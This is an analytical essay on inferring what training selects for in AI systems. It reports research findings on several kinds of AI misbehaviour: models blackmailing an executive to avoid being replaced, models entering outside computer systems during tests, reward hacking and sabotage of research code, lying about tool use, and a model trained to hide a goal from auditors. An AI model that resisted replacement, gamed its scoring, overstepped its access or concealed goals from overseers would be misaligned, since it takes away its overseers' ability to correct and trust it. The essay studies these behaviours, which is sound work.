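Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give some. When abstaining earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 75% chance of being right earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average, the same as abstaining.

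*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes two ways benchmarks can affect a model. Developers may use a benchmark as a reward during training, which directly strengthens guessing. Or they may use the scores to decide which finished model to release. This is also selection, but among a small number of candidates.

The revised version of the argument, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models each answered every question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This lowered accuracy for all four. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its score with a one-point penalty for each mistake rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but a developer who looked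 only at accuracy would reject the change.

That shows the incentive exists, but not that it caused the hallucinations in today's assistants. In a talk about the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Some of the evidence fits other causes too. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but raters who liked confident answers could have caused that change.

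Forward tests provide better support. The usual reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an admission of uncertainty. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers took a model that rarely abstained and also gave it 1 point for admitting uncertainty. It then abstained on 55% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

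*KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions often learned to abstain on every question. The training method compares several answers to the same question, so once every answer is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and the model stops learning.

A reward can produce or remove guessing. Showing that benchmarks have in fact produced guessing would require comparing assistants that developers selected for accuracy with otherwise similar ones that they selected with a penalty for mistakes. The pretraining explanation has much firmer support, but it covers only base models.

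### Embers of autoregression

Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, from a known objective to the features it should produce. Their paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), compares the quirks of language models to people's love of fatty food, which suited an earlier environment better than the present one. They predicted that training a model to guess each word from the words before it (*autoregression*) would make it sensitive to how probable an answer is as a piece of text, even in tasks where that probability should not matter. They expected the probability of the question to have a smaller effect.

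One test used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule completely determines the answer, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

We can picture the model as combining the evidence from the letters with how common each word is in that position. Suppose the letters favour the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times more common there. The model then favours the wrong word by 5 to 1. Training selected for using such frequencies because they help to predict text, and the mistakes are a by-product.

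This is good evidence because the researchers derived an odd and fairly specific error from the objective. Most objectives for an assistant would favour decoding both kinds of message equally well. But the result probably can't distinguish next-word prediction from similar objectives, such as filling in missing words, which also reward knowing which words tend to occur together.

Reasoning models show the effect of adding a further training objective. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did better than earlier models on many of the tasks but was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more before answering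 when the answer was improbable. Reinforcement learning had therefore not erased the effect of pretraining, perhaps partly because the model also generates its reasoning word by word.

Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since o1. A model that decoded every message correctly would show no difference in accuracy between probable and improbable messages, but it might still need more steps for the improbable ones, so reasoning length would be the better measure.

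### Blackmail in sixteen models

The cause of some shared traits is disputed even though developers have access to the training. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The behaviour almost disappeared when nobody planned to replace the model and its assigned goal did not conflict with the company's plans.

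The models may have picked up the behaviour from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fight for survival. Alternatively, post-training may have rewarded reaching a goal by any means. The test itself may also have made the models behave alike. Lynch and colleagues had deliberately left the models no harmless way to reach their goals, and had placed the affair and the planned replacement close together in a short set of emails. They acknowledged that a model might use the affair because details introduced in a story usually matter later.

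Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test. That counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious test. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic now think the cause was a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models. That training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included no tasks in which the model used tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

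Some of their evidence for this comes from changing the training text. They trained a base model on invented stories in which AIs behaved well, then gave it the same generic chat training as a comparison model. Misbehaviour fell significantly, although the stories were not about blackmail. With a larger collection that also explained Anthropic's principles for Claude, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning did not undo these gains, and behaviour improved further. That is hard to explain if the reward caused the misbehaviour.

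In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This makes more sense if safety training tied good behaviour to the Claude character than if training taught the model that sabotage is a good way to reach goals. In the second case, the name should have made little difference.

But a remedy can work without reversing the cause, so stories about well-behaved AIs might have reduced blackmail even if a reward had originally produced it. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the effect of training text more directly in 2026 by pretraining models on different amounts of writing about AI. The models behaved worse when given extra documents about badly behaved AIs and better when given extra documents about well-behaved ones. Together with Kutasov and colleagues' results, this makes training text the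 best-supported of the three explanations, at least for Claude. If other companies' models learned from the same stories, their resemblance is closer to common descent than to convergence.

The reward may have contributed by failing to discourage blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues used their preference model to pick good responses to similar scenarios, and training on its choices worked less well than training on responses picked by a language model instructed to look for good behaviour. They believe the preference model was poor at judging what was appropriate in these situations. A reward like that would not have selected for blackmail, but it would not have reliably removed it either.

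Their attempts to remove the behaviour also show that a test score may reveal little. They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. Misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's values, it fell to about 3%. A set of conversations about users' own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with about a tenth as much text.

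The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero for blackmail, yet it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than later models. Two models with the same score on this test may therefore have very little else in common.

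### A shared test setting

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outside computer systems during tests. The models may share a disposition to break out of the limits set for them, but Meta's and Google's cases involved the same testing partner, so those two models may also have shared a test setting.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that one test set-up in ten has a fault that leads almost any capable model to enter outside systems 90% of the time, and that in the other nine a model with no special disposition does so 1% of the time. Two such models tested in separately built set-ups would both enter outside systems about 1% of the time. If they shared a single set-up, both would do so about 8% of the time, roughly eight times as often, even though the models themselves were no different.

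This is a form of Galton's problem in which the common source is the test instead of an ancestor. *Agentic Misalignment* has a version of it, because one team wrote the scenarios for all 16 models. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same models in several set-ups built by different people. The set-up is the more likely cause if most models misbehave in one and hardly any do in the others, whereas the model is the more likely cause if it misbehaves in every set-up.

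### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can check an inference about a model's training only if someone knows how the model was trained. Samuel Marks and colleagues created such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of preference models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five without being trained to, so it had apparently learned the general goal of pleasing preference models.

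Four teams that did not know about this goal had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, and had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The last method worked because the model had learned to conceal the goal only when it wrote as the assistant, much as Claude's good behaviour depended partly on its name.

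Anthropic researchers later gave the same problem to an AI agent. It found the hidden goal in about 13% of single investigations, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. People and agents may miss a goal for lack of time as much as for lack of evidence, so a failed audit is weak evidence that the model has no hidden goal.

Auditors' success rate on models with hidden goals is only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which also depends on how often they report a hidden goal in models without one. If auditors report a hidden goal in 75% of the models that have one and in 30% of those that don't, a report favours a hidden goal by only 2.5 to 1. Marks and colleagues' auditing game used a single model, which had a hidden goal, so it could not measure how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

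*AuditBench*, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, contains 56 models that cover 14 hidden behaviours, each trained in by several methods. Auditors had more success with models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than with models that had learned it from demonstrations. Ordinary sycophancy probably comes from examples and ratings rather than from documents describing it, so it is more like the behaviours that were harder to audit.

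## What an inferred objective says about present goals and new systems

An auditor has to look for a model's goal because even a complete record of its training would not establish what the model now pursues. An animal's evolutionary history likewise does not establish what the animal now pursues, and the human taste for sugar is the usual example. In the wild, sweetness mostly comes from ripe fruit and honey, so an animal that likes sweet food will tend to eat food rich in energy. Convergent evolution supports this explanation. In 2012 Peihua Jiang and colleagues examined the sweet receptor gene in 12 species of Carnivora and found a broken copy in seven of them. All seven eat only meat, and the breaks had occurred independently. Lineages with nothing sweet in their diet apparently tend to lose the ability to taste sweetness.

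This is good evidence of what selection favoured, but not of what someone choosing a diet drink wants. The drink has the sweetness without the energy, and many people buy it for that reason. Mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to prefer sugar water to plain water, apparently because their bodies respond to the sugar after they swallow it, so sweetness is not the only thing behind the preference. People seem to pursue a collection of *proxies*, quantities that correlated with the objective while selection was at work.

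### Two objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the purpose an optimisation process gave a system from any goal of the system's own. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but it isn't trying to do anything. They reserve the word *optimiser* for a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. If training produces such a network, the *base objective* is how training scores the network, and the *mesa-objective*, which is one kind of learned goal, is how the network scores its own options.

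If the network is good at pursuing its goal, the two are related by

θ* = argmax_θ O_base(π_θ), where π_θ = argmax_π O_mesa(π | θ)

Here θ is the network's weights, π_θ is its behaviour, and argmax picks out whatever gives the highest average score. O_base depends only on behaviour, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour during training get the same score. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things do equally well in those mazes, but in a maze with blue doors and a red object elsewhere, the second would go to the red object instead of a door.

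Hubinger and colleagues expect proxies to be common, partly because many more wrong goals than right ones fit the training data. A proxy can also take less computation to pursue. A child who dislikes pain has an immediate reason to avoid stubbing its toe, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Proxies can also be simpler to specify. Early humans could see food but had no way to learn about DNA, so a brain that aimed at spreading genes would have needed a built-in model of them.

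These are arguments about what is likely. Hubinger and colleagues present the comparison with evolution as an analogy that does not hold in detail. For example, training adjusts a network's weights directly, whereas evolution has to encode a brain's design in DNA. Short, simple goals may therefore have been more of an advantage in brains than in networks.

### The coin at the end of the level

An experimenter can create this kind of ambiguity on purpose and see how training resolves it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the level. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few sets of moves. In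 training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it seems to pursue something else. To distinguish this from a loss of skill, they used a small grid world and calculated the probability that a path came from a policy heading for some destination rather than one with arbitrary responses. The probability was over 99.9% for a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for one that had memorised a route and then got stuck.

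In the first result, the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent also had a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward and guides training, and the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The same reward had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin in one agent.

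It is a little unclear whether the coin attracted the agent at all. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.5% for a program that always moved right and jumped at random. They think the trained agent was just better at avoiding hazards, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Someone who saw only the 59.1% figure could easily conclude that the agent's goal was to get coins and that it was bad at getting them.

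Adding a few training levels that separate the two goals makes a large difference. The agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of Langosco and colleagues' training levels. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of those levels, it loses only 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9%, of the available reward, so even slight selection for the right goal can be enough to improve performance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. But an agent looking for cheese in a maze kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large part of the maze during training.

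An agent can also learn a proxy instead of the objective when the two match only imperfectly. In another game, keys open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, and it learned to collect keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect unneeded keys before opening the last chest.

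If nothing in training separates two goals, something other than the objective must determine which one the system pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the images or the learning algorithm. Someone who had inferred the reward exactly could not have predicted this preference from it alone.

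Armstrong and colleagues tried supplying the missing information after the initial training. Their agent explored new levels without any reward and produced two candidate rewards that both fitted its training, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at a picture of each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard to check, but a single choice by a person could plausibly resolve the ambiguity in the training levels.

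### Does a trained agent seek reward?

Agents might also learn to pursue reward itself, though Alexander Turner argues against assuming this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would have to reliably give up the pizza to get the reward.

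His doubts come from what reward does in the training algorithm. In the simplest version, each action changes the weights by

Δθ = η R ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely, R is the reward that followed, and η sets the size of the step. Reward appears only as a multiplier. It determines how strongly training reinforces whatever computation led to the action, and that computation may be about pizza, coins or moving right. If an agent never tampers with its reward signal, training never directly reinforces tampering.

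Turner added a note in 2023 saying that his argument concerns methods of this general type, which train a policy without planning ahead. Critics point to systems such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which searches for moves that lead to a win and so pursues something very close to its reward. Others think he has shown only that reinforcement learning need not produce a reward seeker. The formula supports this narrower claim, since it allows the reinforced computation to be about reward. The model in Marks and colleagues' audit apparently learned to please preference models, even in ways its training had never rewarded.

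Reward hacking is a good test because it separates reward from the intended task. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, but for inferring goals the two are nearly opposites. The CoinRun agent did badly on the reward used in its training, while a hacking model does well on it because the flaw is part of the objective, whatever the developers meant to reward.

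The survey argues that hacking is no longer a collection of local bugs, because current models can reason about how people evaluate them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives this some experimental support. It compares two versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, one of which learned to hack during reinforcement learning. As training went on, that version was deceptive about its tools more often, for example by claiming to have run code when it had not, and the other version did so less often.

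In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, such as writing poems. The models then preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when given the chance, wrote themselves generous reward functions. This looks more like seeking reward than we would expect from Turner's argument. But the models learned by imitating written examples, and his argument is about learning from reward.

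In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks where the cheating worked. Once the model began to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When it worked on the code for the researchers' own project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

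Both cases had the same scoring and reinforced the same cheating, but they differed in whether cheating broke the rules or followed instructions. Even an observer who had perfectly reconstructed the objective, including its flaws, would have needed to know how the prompts were worded to predict what the model would do elsewhere.

### Basins of attraction

Predicting the features of systems that nobody has built yet requires the further assumption that the pressures behind known cases will act on them too. Kulveit and Hadshar, who imagined the alien scientists, think this assumption is promising for advanced AI. Evolution is not a clever search process, but it has run for billions of years and has covered ways of processing information and controlling behaviour as well as bodies. If a feature keeps appearing in very different species, and again in human culture and technology, the pressure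 behind it probably does not depend on being biological. Their candidates for such features include agency, intelligence, multicellularity and, more speculatively, sentience.

They picture possible designs as a space with *attractor states*, towards which selection pulls. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting points from which the pull leads there. As a very simple example, suppose that a trait x changes at the rate

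dx/dt = x − x³

Lineages that start above 0 approach 1, and those that start below 0 approach −1. If every known lineage started between 0.1 and 3, they will all converge on 1, and the data will contain no evidence that lineages can also approach −1. Similarly, we would learn little about animals without a backbone from a hundred more vertebrates with the shark's shape, but a good deal from one squid. Kulveit and Hadshar warn that it can be very hard to work out what a convergent feature depends on. Some of the convergence that AI researchers take for granted may have a basin of attraction that doesn't include AI.

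Biologists can check how quickly convergence fades as lineages become more distant. Ord and Summers (2015), in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, collected over a hundred published examples of animals independently adapting in similar ways. Reports fell steeply with distance. If history made no difference, most examples should involve distant relatives, because a large family tree has more distant pairs than close ones. Among mammals that had separated within the last 10 million years, similar body structures were nearly 80 times as common as expected if history did not matter. Physiology came closer to the pattern expected without history, and different structures that do the same job, like the labrids' jaws, seemed to depend least on ancestry.

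Biologists may look harder at close relatives. Ord and Summers reply that this should distort every kind of trait equally, though they admit that people who study body structure may work differently from those who study behaviour. If the pattern is real, it suggests that AI systems are more likely to share functions with animals than to share the structures that perform them.

### Grading a convergence before copying it

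Engineers who imitate nature face a more practical version of the same problem. Polašek (2026), in *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design*, proposes grading a natural solution before anyone spends money copying it. The grade depends partly on what recurs. If unrelated animals solve the same problem, such as sticking to a surface, this shows only that the problem is real. Recurring structures are better evidence, and recurring mechanisms are the best, because a mechanism is what an engineer can reproduce. Recurring chemistry is harder to interpret, since animals may use a substance just because their cells can make it.

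Geckos, spiders and several groups of insects independently evolved feet with fine hairs. The hairs improve grip by dividing the contact into many small ones, and the effect depends on a few measurable quantities, such as the hairs' width and stiffness. Engineers have reproduced this effect in patterned plastics, though dirt and repeated use still cause problems.

Polašek ranks function lowest, while Ord and Summers found that function recurs most widely. Both can be right, because a shared function is the kind of convergence most likely to appear in a new system but tells us the least about how that system will work.

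The other half of the grade is *reducibility*, which is high when a function needs few parts. Mussels' underwater glue is not convergent, but engineers can copy it because much of its effect comes from a simple chemical group. The naked mole-rat's resistance to cancer is neither convergent nor easy to reduce, which makes it a poor candidate for copying. The grading relies heavily on judgement, and Polašek lists limb regeneration under high convergence in one place and low in another. The proposal's main safeguard is its last step, building the copy and comparing it with the best existing alternative.

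Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, sets similar conditions for useful analogies between intelligent systems, drawing on Herbert Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. The two systems must do the same job in relation to their surroundings, and it must be possible to describe how they do it without the details that differ. Simon's example is electricity, which obeys the same equations whether it comes from a nuclear or a coal-fired power station. Ammann thinks intelligent behaviour can be described this way too. These conditions are sensible, but people often disagree about whether advanced AI meets the first. For example, we can say that evolution and AI developers both select without knowing whether they select for anything similar.

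### Wolves and spaniels

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would tend to make AI systems selfish and power-seeking. He relied on Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems in a competitive market arguably meet all three.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, which establish that selection is happening but not what it favours. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and a dog that attacks people may never get to breed. Wild animals are selfish because of blind selection, in which nobody chooses the criteria. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison for AI systems as long as people decide which ones to develop and release. They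 add that developers borrow freely from one another and make large, planned changes, whereas evolution mostly works through small inherited ones.

Hendrycks took a selection process from biology and assumed that its objective applied too. That criticism seems right, but the comparison with domestication is only partly reassuring. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to be vicious. They also quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". Similarly, developers who rewarded answers that people liked got some flattery as well as helpfulness.

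A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this presupposes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. Their reply works against Hendrycks, but even a system with no history of selection for selfishness could have reasons to hide, because self-preservation is useful for many goals. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave that argument aside.

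They also compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, which became safer under competition because customers and regulators cared about accidents. They accept that AI has many more ways to go wrong and that its developers understand it less well. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power, blind selection could produce the traits he fears.

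### Natural or convergent abstractions

People also hope that new systems will share human concepts. An *abstraction* is a summary that leaves out most details, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the world itself supplies simple abstractions that are useful in many contexts, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, by Jan Kulveit, accepts that minds often arrive at the same abstractions but doesn't take this as proof that the world supplies them. Learners form the same abstractions when they are under similar pressures and learn from similar data, and they may stop doing so when either changes.

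The best case for natural abstractions is mathematical. If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who knows this can't use one flip to better predict another. The 70% can also be estimated from almost any large batch of flips. Two observers who see separate sets of 500 flips will usually have estimates within 6 percentage points of each other. Wentworth and David Lorell call a quantity with both properties a *natural latent*, and have proved results about when different learners must arrive at equivalent ones.

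Kulveit accepts such results as one important source of convergence. He also thinks the pressure to compress is very general. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers, while treating it as one object with a position and a speed takes only a few. He therefore expects that visitors from another planet would have arithmetic, geometry and rough ideas of objects. But other abstractions may depend on a learner's size, its senses or the human writing it has read, so the visitors would probably have concepts of apples and money only if they studied Earth.

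Most of the available evidence doesn't favour either hypothesis. Both predict that similar networks will learn similar representations from similar data, as in the work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio for that result is close to 1. Agreement between very different learners would be more informative.

One person who replied to Kulveit thought that the important pressures, to predict well and to use little time and space, were nearly universal. On that view, learners with different senses should still share many abstractions. The hypothesis would be weaker and less interesting if convergence required learners to have much more in common.

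Another objected that whether things form a cluster depends on how one measures them. Colours that are close together on a red-green-blue scale may be far apart on a scale of hue, saturation and lightness. A defender of natural abstractions answered that information theory avoids this problem. If one smoothly warps a plot of two groups of points until no clusters are visible, each point still carries exactly as much information about its group, because the warp can be reversed.

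That is true of what the data contain, but it doesn't determine what a learner will find. Encryption is also reversible, yet it hides every concept in a text from anyone without the key. The defender conceded that the two groups in the warped picture were too hard for people to see. The abstractions a brain or network finds must depend partly on what it can compute, which is the sort of contingency Kulveit has in mind.

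### Classifiers under pressure

Kulveit's main example is work by Stanislav Fort and a colleague on image classifiers that mistake an apple for a toaster after someone searches for the right small changes to the pixels. A search with no hostile aim, such as one for the picture that a classifier scores as most apple-like, also leads away from the human concept of an apple. The classifier's concept and the human one had matched on the training examples, as the coin and the right-hand wall had.

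In Kulveit's account, requiring consistent answers across several resolutions made Fort's classifiers much more human-like. For example, an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark contour and reused the white of the cloud as snow. Kulveit concludes that networks trained on photographs converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if their architecture makes them treat objects alike at different scales.

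Later tests weaken the example. In 2024 Jie Zhang and colleagues showed that the design worked partly by making it harder for an attacker to calculate which changes would succeed. When they adapted their attacks to the design, accuracy on attacked pictures fell from 48% to 14% on one standard set of images and from 62% to 11% on another. Using several resolutions was evidently not enough to give the classifiers human concepts. The result supports Kulveit's more general warning, because the agreement again looked much closer before anyone had searched hard enough for disagreement.

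He is especially concerned about concepts such as goodness. Some people see the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, as a sign that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If the concept is natural, a capable system that learns from human data should end up close to it. If systems converge on it only within a narrow basin, a model could be genuinely good in ordinary situations and still go wrong once people rely on its concept and optimise hard for it.

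The person who defended the near-universal pressures guessed that human goodness is not a natural abstraction. Another suggested that it is convergent among people because they are social primates, and that intelligent social insects might not share it. Someone else replied that instincts differ from concepts, since people have a concept of pure altruism without being purely altruistic. Kulveit says he does not know which kind of abstraction goodness is. We would expect a model to agree with people in ordinary conversation under either hypothesis, so a better test would be to search for cases the model rates as very good and check whether people agree.
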